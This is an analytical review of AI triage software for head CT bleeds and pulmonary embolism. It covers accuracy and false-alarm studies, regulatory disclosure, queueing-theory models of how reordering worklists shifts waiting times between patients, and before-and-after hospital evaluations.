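Two studies from 2026 found roughly one false alarm for every three correct flags on head CTs. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, the software analysed 2,960 scans, correctly flagged 294 of 314 bleeds and raised 101 false alarms. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, which covered 2,153 emergency scans, the software detected 84% of bleeds, and 73.2% of its flags were correct.

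Bleeds appeared in 10.6% of scans in one study and, judging by the accuracy figures, about 15% in the other. The rate in emergency departments is generally lower. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of 6.7% in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. At that rate, the FDA staff's averages imply that about half of all flags would be wrong. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, reports a similar result for unselected emergency patients, with a positive predictive value of 49.6% to 60.8%.

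The same meta-analysis concludes that the absence of a flag is reliable enough for "confident deprioritization", because fewer than 2% of unflagged scans in a typical emergency department show a bleed. That rate is low largely because bleeds are rare, which weakens this argument. If 6.7% of scans show a bleed, software that never flagged anything would still be right on 93.3% of them. The few patients with unflagged bleeds are also the ones a delay can harm.

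Radiology residents, who are still in training, did much better than the software on the 2,153 emergency scans. They found 96.4% of the bleeds, and 97.6% of their positive readings were right. A resident has to open a scan to judge it, so the software could still help by sorting scans that nobody has opened yet.

The software in that study also found a smaller share of bleeds on scans ordered for a suspected bleed (80.6%) than on scans ordered for a suspected blocked artery (94.1%). The extra misses were therefore mostly in patients whose doctors already suspected bleeding and could phone the reading room.

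### Different scanners and new versions

False alarms also depend on the equipment. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, studied 332,809 head CTs from 37 American radiology practices. Aidoc's software had flagged 13,569 of them (4%). The odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners and nearly four times as high when the image contained artefacts. The odds were far lower when the brain had shifted across the midline, a sign of severe swelling or a large bleed.

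The comparison uses only 200 scans that radiologists checked, so the factor of seven is uncertain. According to Flanders and colleagues, all 200 came from the flagged group, so they can't be used to estimate how many bleeds the software missed. The practices that own Philips scanners may also differ in other ways. Still, a hospital would be unlikely to notice such a problem from an average over all scanners.

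Software updates can change accuracy as much as a new scanner can. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* also compared two prototype versions on the same 996 scans. The newer version found 11 more bleeds, but false alarms rose from 22 to 44. Higher sensitivity often brings more false alarms, because software that flags scans on weaker evidence also flags more normal ones. After a hospital installs such an update, its worklist is ordered differently and its old figures for false alarms no longer apply.

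### Clots in the lungs

Mansuri and colleagues tracked Aidoc's PE software in routine use from April 2023 to April 2025 in a health system with 17 facilities. Among 30,678 CT scans of the lung arteries, it flagged 86.8% of those with a clot, which is below the confidence interval from the standalone test. Specificity was 99.1%, compared with 94% in the standalone test, so there was about one false alarm for every 12 correct flags. At 94% specificity, more than a third of the flags would have been wrong.

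Lower sensitivity with higher specificity would be expected from a version that requires more evidence before it flags a scan. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals ran the FDA-cleared version. They also caution against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the patients and the selection of scans differed. In a 2025 meta-analysis that they cite, Farzaei and colleagues found a different pattern for PE software. Outside the original test data, sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.89 and specificity from 0.94 to 0.88.

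The software missed clots more often in smaller arteries. Its sensitivity was 99.3% for saddle clots, which straddle the point where the main lung artery divides, 91.2% for other clots in the main arteries or their first branches, 82.3% for clots in the next branches, and 72.9% for those in the smallest ones. It found 89.7% of acute clots but only 65.3% of the others. The average sensitivity of 86.8% somewhat understates the benefit for triage, because many of the missed clots were not urgent. But the percentages imply that the software missed nearly 80 clots in the main arteries or their first branches over the two years.

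The accuracy figures from daily use are probably too high. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 9,812 of the original 40,490 scans, almost a quarter, because the radiologist's report was inconclusive or described the images as inadequate. Software is likely to be less accurate on the same scans. The remaining reports were the reference standard, and the radiologists who wrote them had seen the software's flags. A flag may have helped a radiologist find a faint clot, which then counted as a success for the software, while a clot that both missed counted as a correct negative.

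*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans of the lung arteries read by 389 radiologists in another American health system, which introduced pulmonary embolism software in stages from August 2019. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. With their reports as the reference standard, the software's positive predictive value would therefore have risen from 70% to 88%, even if the software had not improved. The radiologists may have learned to recognise clots they used to overlook, or they may have become less willing to disagree with the software.

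Rereading the scans without the flags avoids the problem but is slow. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists reread the scans of 200 of 5,042 patients at a London hospital trust, and a third settled disagreements.

Accuracy is lower for incidental clots, those found by chance. Mansuri and colleagues also tested Aidoc's separate product for these clots, and it flagged 336 of 457, or 73.5%, compared with 89.7% in the maker's test. Results in other recent evaluations they cite range from 50.0% to 96.4%. The timing of the contrast dye may explain some of this spread. In the 2026 study *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, sensitivity was 77.8% on scans taken in the late arterial phase and 56.2% on those taken later, when the dye had reached the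 veins.

The software in that study also did not analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans. Its sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it did analyse and 60.0% on all eligible scans. The 60.0% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients with clots will move up the list.

### What makers and hospitals report

Flanders and colleagues write that many users have little objective evidence of whether these tools help, and that not all vendors monitor performance locally. They tried to automate accuracy checks at 14 hospitals by having language models extract the diagnosis from the radiology report for each of 29,766 head CTs that Viz.ai's ICH software had analysed.

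The software's measured accuracy depended partly on which models were used to read the reports. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 1,726 reports that two radiologists checked by hand, 14% were too vague or incomplete to show whether there was a fresh bleed. The hospitals' system did not record how many scans the software had failed to process, so the evaluation could not count those patients.

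The FDA's files often give outsiders little information about these products. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 98 computer-assisted detection, diagnosis and triage products that the agency had cleared by then, 67 of which were triage software. For more than half, the makers did not disclose how they had decided which scans showed the condition. Only 13 of the 98 were covered by peer-reviewed publications, and two by prospective studies, which collect data as patients come in. The review also found that some products differed markedly in clinical function from the older device to which their makers had claimed equivalence.

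Sivakumar and colleagues, cited by Mansuri and colleagues, reviewed cleared radiology AI more broadly. They found in 2025 that 5% of the devices had been tested prospectively and that nearly half of the FDA's decision summaries omitted the study design or sample size. Even a summary with both can omit results a hospital needs. Aidoc's summary for its PE software gives the number of scans and the confidence intervals but doesn't break down results by the clot's location or age, so a hospital could not have learned from it that the software would find nearly all saddle clots and miss about a quarter of the smallest ones.

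## Queueing models of who gains and who waits

Tests on stored scans can't measure how much longer other patients wait when flagged scans move forward, but FDA researchers have calculated it. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues applied queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to a radiology worklist. They also wrote QuCAD, a program that simulates the same list scan by scan. In their model, the time that flagged patients save is added to the waits of other patients on the list.

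### How the model works

In the model, scans arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Reading times also vary randomly, with many short readings and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Without the software, radiologists read scans in order of arrival. With it, they read all flagged scans before any unflagged ones, in order of arrival within each group. The model can also include scans that a doctor has phoned about, which go ahead of all others.

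The length of the queue depends mainly on traffic intensity, written ρ, which is the rate at which scans arrive divided by the rate at which the radiologists on duty can read them. If, on average, one radiologist takes 10 minutes to read a scan and a scan arrives every 12.5 minutes, ρ is 0.8 and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. A queue still forms because scans sometimes arrive in clusters, and the radiologist can't use quiet spells to read scans that haven't arrived yet.

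For one radiologist and an average reading time S, the average wait in arrival order is

W₀ = S × ρ / (1 − ρ).

With 10-minute readings and ρ = 0.8, this comes to 40 minutes, because a new scan has four others ahead of it on average and each takes 10 minutes to read.

The calculation is much harder with several radiologists and three levels of priority. Thompson, Levine and colleagues describe the queue by the number of scans in each group, which gives an infinite grid of possible states. They shrink the grid by merging all the states in which every radiologist is busy with higher-priority scans, since no lower-priority scan can be read until that busy period ends. They then approximate how long these periods last. Finally, they convert numbers of scans into minutes using Little's law, under which the average number of scans in the system equals the arrival rate times the average time each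 scan spends there.

The theoretical results agreed closely with 200 simulations of about 2,000 patients each. The program simulates every patient's wait both with and without the software and compares the two.

### One radiologist and 10-minute readings

The preprint's main example has one radiologist, 10-minute readings and a traffic intensity of 0.8. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, near the averages for cleared products, and 10% of scans show the condition. The software therefore flags 19.4% of scans, 9.5% correctly and 9.9% wrongly.

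Suppose that the radiologist drops the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives and picks it up again later. A flagged scan then waits only for other flagged scans. With p for the share of scans that the software flags, the average waits are

flagged: W₊ = S × pρ / (1 − pρ)

unflagged: W₋ = (W₀ − p × W₊) / (1 − p).

Patients with the condition fall into both groups, because the software misses some of them. Their average wait is Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋, where Se is the sensitivity. The last column of the table shows the waits if the radiologist instead finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one.

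| Average wait in minutes | Arrival order | Flag interrupts reading | Radiologist finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans (19.4%) | 40 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Unflagged scans (80.6%) | 40 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| Scans with the condition (10%) | 40 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| All scans | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Patients with the condition the software looks for wait almost 36 minutes less on average if radiologists interrupt their reading for flagged scans. But the 5% of these patients whose scans the software misses wait 9.2 minutes longer than they would without it. Patients with an urgent condition the software doesn't look for also wait that much longer, unless their doctor phones the reading room.

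### Where the saved minutes come from

The average wait over all scans stays at 40 minutes because the software reorders the scans but doesn't read any of them. The same scans arrive, the radiologist works at the same speed, and an average of just over three scans are waiting at any moment, whatever their order. By Little's law, the average wait therefore can't change.

Among 1,000 scans, the 194 flagged ones wait about 7,400 fewer minutes in total, and the 806 unflagged ones wait that much longer. The average unflagged scan is delayed by about 9 minutes, because 0.92 flagged scans overtake it and each takes 10 minutes to read. A bit more than half of the saved time goes to the 99 patients with false flags, who do not benefit from it.

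Reordering can still be worthwhile, because most of the people who wait nine minutes longer have nothing urgent and the delay does them no harm. It is less worthwhile if many unflagged patients have other emergencies. In this example, one patient with the target condition gains about as much time as four unflagged patients lose. If the list held four equally urgent cases of other kinds for every patient with the target condition, the software would not reduce the total wait for urgent patients. Few worklists can have that many other emergencies, but a hospital can compare the ratio with its own mix of patients.

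Gains and losses balance exactly only if flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read. If flagged scans take longer, moving them forward raises the average wait for the whole list somewhat, because everyone behind them waits for a longer reading. Flagged scans likely do take longer, since a radiologist who finds a clot or a bleed has more to describe and often must make a phone call.

### Interrupting a reading or finishing it

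If radiologists interrupt an unflagged reading to start on a flagged scan, the flagged scan is read another 7.6 minutes sooner. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the model, keeps this interrupting rule because it shows the greatest benefit that patients with the condition could get. The paper acknowledges that some radiologists may prefer to finish the scan they are already reading.

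Unlike most hospital studies, the model defines waiting as the total time a scan spends in the system minus the reading time, so waiting includes any time a half-read scan is set aside. In the example, the radiologist first opens an unflagged scan after 47.3 minutes on average under either rule. The interrupting rule then adds 1.8 minutes of interruptions, which a study that measured waiting only until the first opening would miss.

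The model also assumes that a radiologist loses no time when returning to a half-read scan, but interruptions do slow radiologists down, as described earlier. In the example, a flag would interrupt roughly one unflagged reading in seven. If the radiologist needed two extra minutes to resume each time, traffic intensity would rise from 0.80 to 0.82 and the average wait over the whole list from 40 minutes to about 47. Flagged scans would still wait only 1.8 minutes, while each unflagged scan would wait about 8 minutes longer. That is roughly the time that interrupting saves a flagged scan, and there are four times as many unflagged scans as flagged ones. A department whose radiologists find it hard to resume a complex scan would therefore probably do better to let them finish.

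How long a flagged scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one also depends on the assumed distribution of reading times. If reading times are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, the current reading will take another 10 minutes on average, however long ago it began. If every reading took exactly 10 minutes, a flagged scan would arrive halfway through on average and wait only 5 minutes for the reading to end.

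Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two rules in the 2025 extension of the model. At a traffic intensity (ρ) of 0.8, the gains and the delays were both about 1.25 times as large when flags interrupted reading as when they did not, which matches the ratio in the table. When all readings take equally long on average, the ratio is exactly 1/ρ, so the choice of rule makes little difference on a very congested list, where other flagged scans are usually waiting anyway.

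The paper prints the wrong formulas for radiologists who finish their current case first. Its equations 2 and 3 produce 1.8 and 49.2 minutes, the figures for the interrupting rule. Equations 4 and 5 give the correct 9.5 and 47.3 minutes if V is the average of the squared reading time, which the paper mistakenly calls the variance at one point. The mistake in equations 2 and 3 seems to be confined to the printed formulas, because using them would have given identical results for the two rules.

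### Quiet lists, busy lists and too many flags

The saving depends far more on how busy the radiologist is than on small differences in accuracy. The next table uses the same example, with flags interrupting reading, and varies only the traffic intensity.

| Traffic intensity | Wait in arrival order | Flagged | Unflagged | Average saving with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 min | 0.6 min | 5.2 min | 3.4 min |
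| 0.5 | 10 min | 1.1 min | 12.1 min | 8.4 min |
| 0.8 | 40 min | 1.8 min | 49.2 min | 35.8 min |
| 0.9 | 90 min | 2.1 min | 111.2 min | 82.4 min |

At a traffic intensity of 0.3, most scans go almost straight to the radiologist, so the software can save only a few minutes. At 0.9, it saves well over an hour, but each unflagged patient waits 21 minutes longer. The software is therefore more useful when radiologists are busy, but also riskier for the patients it doesn't flag. Adding a radiologist could save many of these minutes for all patients. Even if twice as many scans arrive for two radiologists, keeping the traffic intensity at 0.8, the average wait when scans are read in arrival order falls to about 18 minutes. Accordingly, Thompson, Levine and colleagues found that the software saved less time with two radiologists than with one.

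The preprint's text gives different figures from the table: about 2 minutes saved at an intensity of 0.3 and about an hour at 0.8. The second figure can't be right, since patients who wait 40 minutes on average can't save 60. The preprint's chart for a nearly identical example shows roughly 36 minutes, which agrees with the formulas.

A pooled analysis of stroke trials by Saver and colleagues estimated that 3.9% more patients had less disability for every 15 minutes of earlier treatment. The preprint also uses this estimate to calculate that saving 40 minutes would help about 11% more stroke patients. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that each minute saved on the worklist brings treatment forward by a full minute.

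Flagging too many scans undoes the benefit. If the software flagged half of all scans in the example, flagged scans would wait 6.7 minutes and unflagged ones 73. A missed case would then wait 33 minutes longer than it would in arrival order, instead of 9 minutes longer. Software that flagged every scan would leave the list in arrival order and save no time.

If a maker lowers the threshold at which its software flags a scan, the average time saved first rises as the software finds more cases, then falls as false alarms increase. The setting that saves the most time on average isn't necessarily best for the whole list, because each extra flag further delays unflagged patients.

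### QuCAD and the Chicago worklist

The FDA researchers used the University of Chicago study to test QuCAD against hospital records. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues took most of the inputs from the hospital's image archive. A new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes on nights, weekends and holidays. The archive recorded when radiologists closed a scan but not when they opened it, so the researchers used the gap between one closure and the next as the reading time. They did this only for residents, who usually read one scan after another. Scans showing pulmonary embolism took 12.1 minutes on average, and all the others took 6.15 minutes.

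The researchers also had to adjust the software's false alarm rate, because the software never checks most of the scans on the list. Across the whole list, the rate was about 0.2%, compared with 10% in the maker's test.

With three radiologists on duty, QuCAD predicted time savings close to those the hospital observed. Times were measured from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report. The observed ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the predicted ranges show the spread between simulations.

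| Time saved for scans with PE | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 29.6 min (23.2 to 38.1) | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 2.1 min (1.8 to 2.6) | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |

The inputs imply a traffic intensity of about 0.95 in working hours and 0.64 at other times. Encouragingly, the model reproduced such a large difference between day and night from little more than the scan arrival rate. The study has since appeared in the Journal of the American College of Radiology, and the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* cites it as evidence that QuCAD is valid for one product and one disease.

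The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the records didn't show how many radiologists were available. The department told the researchers that it usually had three or four. With four in working hours, QuCAD predicts almost no saving, contrary to what the hospital observed. With only two at night, the predicted saving could approach an hour if scans arrived slightly less often than they did. The prediction was therefore right for one plausible staffing level but would have been badly wrong for another. The observed savings are also so uncertain that many other predictions would have fitted them.

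The model is less accurate for the report times themselves. With its inputs, the standard formula for three radiologists gives an average wait of about 35 minutes in working hours before the software was installed. Adding 12 minutes for the reading gives 47 minutes, but the hospital recorded 69. For nights, weekends and holidays, the same calculation gives a total of about 15 minutes, but the hospital recorded 45. The model leaves out the time radiologists spend on breaks, questions and teaching, and the time images take to arrive. These delays cancel out of the before-and-after comparison if they stayed the same. A hospital should use QuCAD to estimate a change in waiting, but not to predict the waits themselves.

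The study measured only scans with PE, but its inputs also allow a rough estimate of the delay to other scans. The software would flag only about 1 in 200 scans on the whole list, so an unflagged scan would wait less than half a minute longer on average, even in working hours. A single narrow product adds little delay on a large mixed worklist, but the delay becomes serious when a hospital keeps a separate list on which flags are common, or installs many products at once.

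### Several products on one worklist

Many hospitals now run several triage products, so Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to any number of diseases and products. Users of their program, multi-QuCAD, can choose whether flags interrupt reading and how to rank flags from different products.

They used three stroke scenarios to show what happens. In all of them, 30% of scans are CT angiograms, which can show a large-vessel occlusion (LVO), and 70% are head CTs without contrast, which can show a bleed. The scenarios differ in the diseases on the list and the software that the hospital has installed:

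- The list contains LVO and subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the outer coverings of the brain. The hospital has software only for LVO.
- The hospital adds software for subdural haemorrhage.
- The list also contains subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the fluid-filled space around the brain. No software looks for it.

Mastrianni and colleagues give most of their results as curves. The changes below come from applying the formulas for the interrupting rule to their settings, with a traffic intensity of 0.8 and 30-minute readings for all scans. Without software, everyone waits 120 minutes. The last two columns compare reading flagged scans in order of arrival with reading those flagged for suspected LVO first.

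| Change in average wait, minutes | LVO software only | Both products, pooled | Both products, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVO | −109 | −102 | −107 |
| Subdural haemorrhage | +7 | −104 | −102 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | +7 | +24 | +24 |

The second product greatly helps patients with subdural bleeding and delays LVO patients by only a few minutes, but it more than triples the delay for patients with subarachnoid bleeding, who now wait behind patients flagged by either product. A hospital that looked only at the first two groups would probably consider the product a success. Subarachnoid bleeding is urgent but neither product targets it, and Mastrianni and colleagues argue that any assessment of triage software should include such untargeted urgent cases.

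Choosing between pooling and ranking matters much less for these patients, because it only changes the order among flagged scans. Flagged scans wait 6.8 minutes when pooled. Ranking cuts the wait to 1.4 minutes for scans flagged for LVO and raises it to 8.6 for those flagged for subdural bleeding. Ranking achieves less if the radiologist finishes the current scan first, because even the most urgent scan has to wait for a 30-minute reading to end. The waits are then about 25 minutes for LVO and 31 for subdural bleeding, compared with 29 for pooled flags.

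Ranking flags seems sensible when one condition is clearly more urgent and its software raises few false alarms. Otherwise the top-ranked product's false alarms delay real cases that another product has found. Mastrianni and colleagues show this by making the LVO software flag more and more scans. Patients with LVO gain at first, but patients with subdural bleeding steadily lose part of their advantage, and they lose slightly more when flags are ranked. Without subdural software, the delay for these patients grows to about 50 minutes.

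False alarms can also shorten the wait for patients whose disease the software doesn't target. The subdural software checks every head CT, including those with subarachnoid bleeding, and mistakenly flags some of them. If it raised enough false alarms, patients with subarachnoid bleeding would on average save time instead of being delayed. In a fourth, invented scenario with nine diseases and four products, patients with one untargeted disease gain a little time because two error-prone products check the same kind of scan. A hospital could hardly rely on this effect, since the same false alarms would delay other patients.

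These delays depend on assumed values that look high. Mastrianni and colleagues set the reading time at 30 minutes, while residents in Chicago needed about 6 to 12 minutes per scan. Waits in the model are proportional to reading time, so with 10-minute readings the 24-minute delay would be 8 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues also assume that 21% of head CTs show subdural bleeding and another 5.3% subarachnoid bleeding, far more than the 6.7% for all bleeds that Flanders and colleagues cite for emergency departments. If only 5% showed subdural bleeding, the software would flag fewer scans and the delay would fall from 24 minutes to about 9.

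The third scenario is also somewhat artificial. Mastrianni and colleagues lacked accuracy figures for each type of bleed, so they gave the subdural software the average accuracy of products for intracranial haemorrhage in general. Such a product would probably flag many subarachnoid bleeds correctly. The scenario better represents urgent conditions that really have no software on the list.

Nobody has yet checked multi-QuCAD against a hospital's records. That would require data on every condition on the worklist and when each scan arrived and was opened, which Mastrianni and colleagues could not obtain. They instead compared their simulations with the formulas. Most results agreed to within 10%, though the difference reached 25% for subarachnoid bleeding when reading times varied between diseases. This shows that the program calculates correctly, but does not test whether a hospital works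 as the model assumes. The model treats diseases as independent, gives each patient at most one disease per type of scan, and compares the software with reading scans strictly in order of arrival. The three stroke scenarios also have only one radiologist, which the researchers chose to show the largest likely gains and delays.

The FDA added multi-QuCAD to its catalogue on 4 May 2026. Makers can now use the program to estimate a product's benefits and the delays it causes other patients before they sell it, and hospitals can use it to try out different settings. The special controls of 2018 don't require makers to estimate the delays.

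### Chest X-rays and a limit on waiting

Researchers outside the FDA began simulating reordered worklists earlier, with chest X-rays. In a 2019 simulation by Annarumma and colleagues, the average delay for critical X-rays fell from 11.2 days to 2.7, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. A saving this large is possible only where reports already take many days. In such a backlog, referring doctors often have to look for dangerous findings themselves, so some patients would have received treatment before the report even without reordering.

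*Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* reports that Nam and colleagues found prioritisation cut the time to a report from 56 minutes to 11 for critical X-rays, but only from 35 to 31 for urgent ones.

Averages like these leave out the patients whom the software misses. Ivo Baltruschat and colleagues therefore also looked at the longest waits in their 2020 simulation, *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They modelled the university hospital in Hamburg, using the times of 1,408 real X-rays to work out how fast images arrived and radiologists reported them at each hour of the day. These times included breaks, phone calls and night shifts, which the FDA model leaves out. They simulated 11,000 days and about a million X-rays.

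The software looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax as the most urgent. The researchers tried one setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the X-rays without a given finding, and another that missed 5% of those with it. The table gives turnaround times in minutes, from the creation of the X-ray to the finished report.

| | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
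|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| Few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Few missed cases | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| Few false alarms, with a limit on waiting | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

Both settings more than halved the average turnaround for pneumothorax, but the longest turnaround rose by about five hours or more. The more sensitive setting did not shorten the longest turnaround compared with the other. It missed 5% of pneumothoraces, compared with 18% for the other, but it also raised many more false alarms, so a patient it missed could wait behind more flagged X-rays.

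The row for perfect software helps separate the effect of errors from the effect of reordering. Patients with normal X-rays wait even longer with perfect software, because every X-ray with a finding goes ahead of theirs. That delay is harmless if their X-rays really are normal. For pneumothorax, perfect software lowers the average turnaround by only another five minutes but cuts the longest from nearly 20 hours to a little over five. Today's software may well be more accurate than the 2020 version, and the patients who would benefit most are the few the older version would have missed.

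Baltruschat and colleagues tested a rule that moves an X-ray to the front of the list once it has waited longer than a set limit, whether or not the software has flagged it. For pneumothorax, the rule cut the longest turnaround from 1,178 minutes to 979 and raised the average by about three minutes. Normal X-rays waited only half a minute longer on average, and their longest turnaround fell by more than 11 hours. These small average delays are worth accepting because the rule protects patients whom the software has missed and those with conditions that no software looks for.

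The rule doesn't remove the risk, though. For every finding, the longest turnaround was still longer than in arrival order, and for congestion (fluid build-up in the lungs) it was 1,357 minutes against 916. These figures don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that the rule keeps the longest turnaround as short as in arrival order. Each maximum also describes a single patient among many thousands, so it is less stable than an average. The average turnaround of missed pneumothoraces would have been more informative, but the researchers don't report it.

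If the limit is too long, a patient with a missed pneumothorax may come to harm before the rule takes effect, but a limit that is too short moves so many routine X-rays to the front of the list that flagged patients lose their advantage. In the example with one radiologist and 10-minute readings, about 7% of scans wait more than two hours even in arrival order. Most of these arrive when the list is already long, so a two-hour limit would move many routine scans to the front just when flagged patients most need to go first.

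## Comparisons of hospitals before and after installation

Queueing models predict that triage software saves a lot of time on a busy worklist and almost none on a quiet one. A hospital that has installed the software can check this by comparing its records from the months before and after installation. Such studies are cheap because the hospital's computers already log when each scan arrives and when its report is ready. They are fairly good for determining whether reports came sooner, but much worse for determining what caused the change.

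### Other changes in the same months

One American health system installed triage software for intracranial haemorrhage in January 2018. Davis, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage*, compared about 25,000 emergency and inpatient cases from the six months before installation with about as many from the six months after. Average turnaround time fell from 75 to 69 minutes across all sites, and from 67 to 59 minutes at the level 1 trauma centre. A review by Cellina and colleagues quotes the trauma centre's figures. Another review, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, quotes the figures for all sites but describes them as coming from emergency settings, although they include inpatients.

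Both pairs include patients without a bleed. If the software marked 15% of the scans, turnaround for those scans would have had to fall by 40 minutes to lower the overall average by six, and it probably fell by far less. *Utilizing Machine Learning to Improve ED and In-Patient Throughput*, an earlier conference abstract on the project by Davis, Rao and colleagues (2019), reports that turnaround for scans showing a bleed fell from 53 minutes to 46. Turnaround apparently fell by about the same amount for scans with and without bleeding, which reordering can't explain.

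Emergency patients without a bleed also went home or to a ward an average of 46 minutes sooner, and patients with a bleed 36 minutes sooner. The 36-minute difference had a p-value of 0.456, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in almost half of such comparisons. Cellina and colleagues quote the reduction for patients without a bleed as if it applied to everyone. Something other than the software evidently made these hospitals faster. The season may have contributed, because American residents start in July and the earlier half-year had the least experienced readers.

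Some researchers instead compare flagged and unflagged scans from the same months, so that staffing and season are the same for both. But a patient with a bleed is often visibly ill, and a worried doctor may phone to have the scan read sooner whether or not the software flags it. The comparison also counts any delay to unflagged scans as time saved for flagged ones. In the earlier queueing example, if the radiologist finishes each scan before opening a flagged one, unflagged scans wait almost 38 minutes longer than flagged ones, but the software saves flagged patients only 30.5 minutes.

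Some of the researchers also have commercial ties. Melissa Davis disclosed in the conference abstract that she was an adviser to Nines AI. Other studies are more independent. Aidoc neither funded nor took part in Thompson, Fergus and colleagues' University of Chicago study of its pulmonary embolism (PE) software.

### Head CTs that doctors ordered as routine

For brain haemorrhage, triage software saves the most time on scans that nobody had marked as urgent. In early 2017 Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, used software built by its own researchers to check 347 routine head CTs of outpatients and inpatients. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) reports that the software raised 94 of these scans to "stat" priority, and that radiologists interpreted those 94 after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for the scans that stayed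 routine.

The waits of 512 and 19 minutes both come from the same eleven weeks, so they don't show that waits fell after installation. The paper still concludes that the software can cut the time to diagnosis of new outpatient bleeds by 96%. Radiologists found bleeding on 60 of the 94 upgraded scans, but only five were new bleeds in outpatients.

The comparison is still fairly persuasive. Doctors had ordered all 347 scans as routine, so the unflagged ones give a reasonable idea of how long the flagged ones would have waited. Geisinger's radiologists typically read stat scans within an hour, so the change from routine to stat is enough to explain why they read the flagged scans so quickly. The software upgraded only about one scan a day, so it is unlikely to have delayed other patients much.

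Arbabshirani and colleagues describe two of the five patients. An 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner had been confused for a week, and her doctor had at first blamed an anti-anxiety drug. A radiologist read her scan after 39 minutes, the hospital then reversed the blood thinner, and the bleed did not grow. A 76-year-old man had headaches and dizziness six weeks after falling down stairs. A radiologist read his scan after 8 minutes, but doctors at first only observed the bleed and operated 12 days later. Saving several hours may well have protected the woman from a larger bleed, but it probably made little difference to the man.

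*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) found a similar gap for outpatients at the University of Chicago, which used Aidoc's haemorrhage software. The study covers May 2020 to February 2021 and also compares flagged with unflagged scans. The times below are in minutes, from when a scan was completed until one of five participating radiologists first opened it.

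| | Emergency | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 201 of 3,599 | 1,457 of 3,587 | 39 of 418 |
| Median wait, unflagged | 16 | 298 | 326 |
| Median wait, flagged | 14 | 298 | 35 |
| Average wait, unflagged | 85 | 390 | 674 |
| Average wait, flagged | 72 | 352 | 70 |

The average outpatient difference of about ten hours is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 39 flagged scans. For inpatients, the average difference of 38 minutes was statistically significant, but the median wait was the same, about five hours, for flagged scans and the others.

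The software flagged 41% of the inpatient scans, many of them probably repeat scans of patients already known to have a bleed. Radiologists learn nothing new from a flag on such a scan. Moving so many scans forward also changes the order much less than moving a few would.

### Head CTs from emergency departments

The software can save less time on emergency scans, since Ginat's radiologists opened half of the unflagged ones within 16 minutes. The 13-minute difference between the averages was not statistically significant. Emergency waits vary so much that the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 38 minutes to a delay of 13, so the study doesn't rule out an effect.

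The way the software delivers its flag also matters. O'Neill and colleagues tried three methods at an academic neuroradiology practice between September 2017 and March 2019. Their study is the subject of a commentary by Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*. Radiologists first got a pop-up on a side monitor, then a mark on the worklist, and finally a worklist reordered by the flags. The pop-up and the mark had no measurable effect on waits or turnaround times. With reordering, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5, adjusted for queue length.

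O'Neill and colleagues' results support the finding in Momin and colleagues' review that reordering saves more time than passive notification. The review compared different hospitals, while O'Neill and colleagues tried all three methods at one practice. The difference was greatest for scans ordered as routine. Across all scans it was only three and a half minutes, which would rarely change the outcome for a patient with a bleed.

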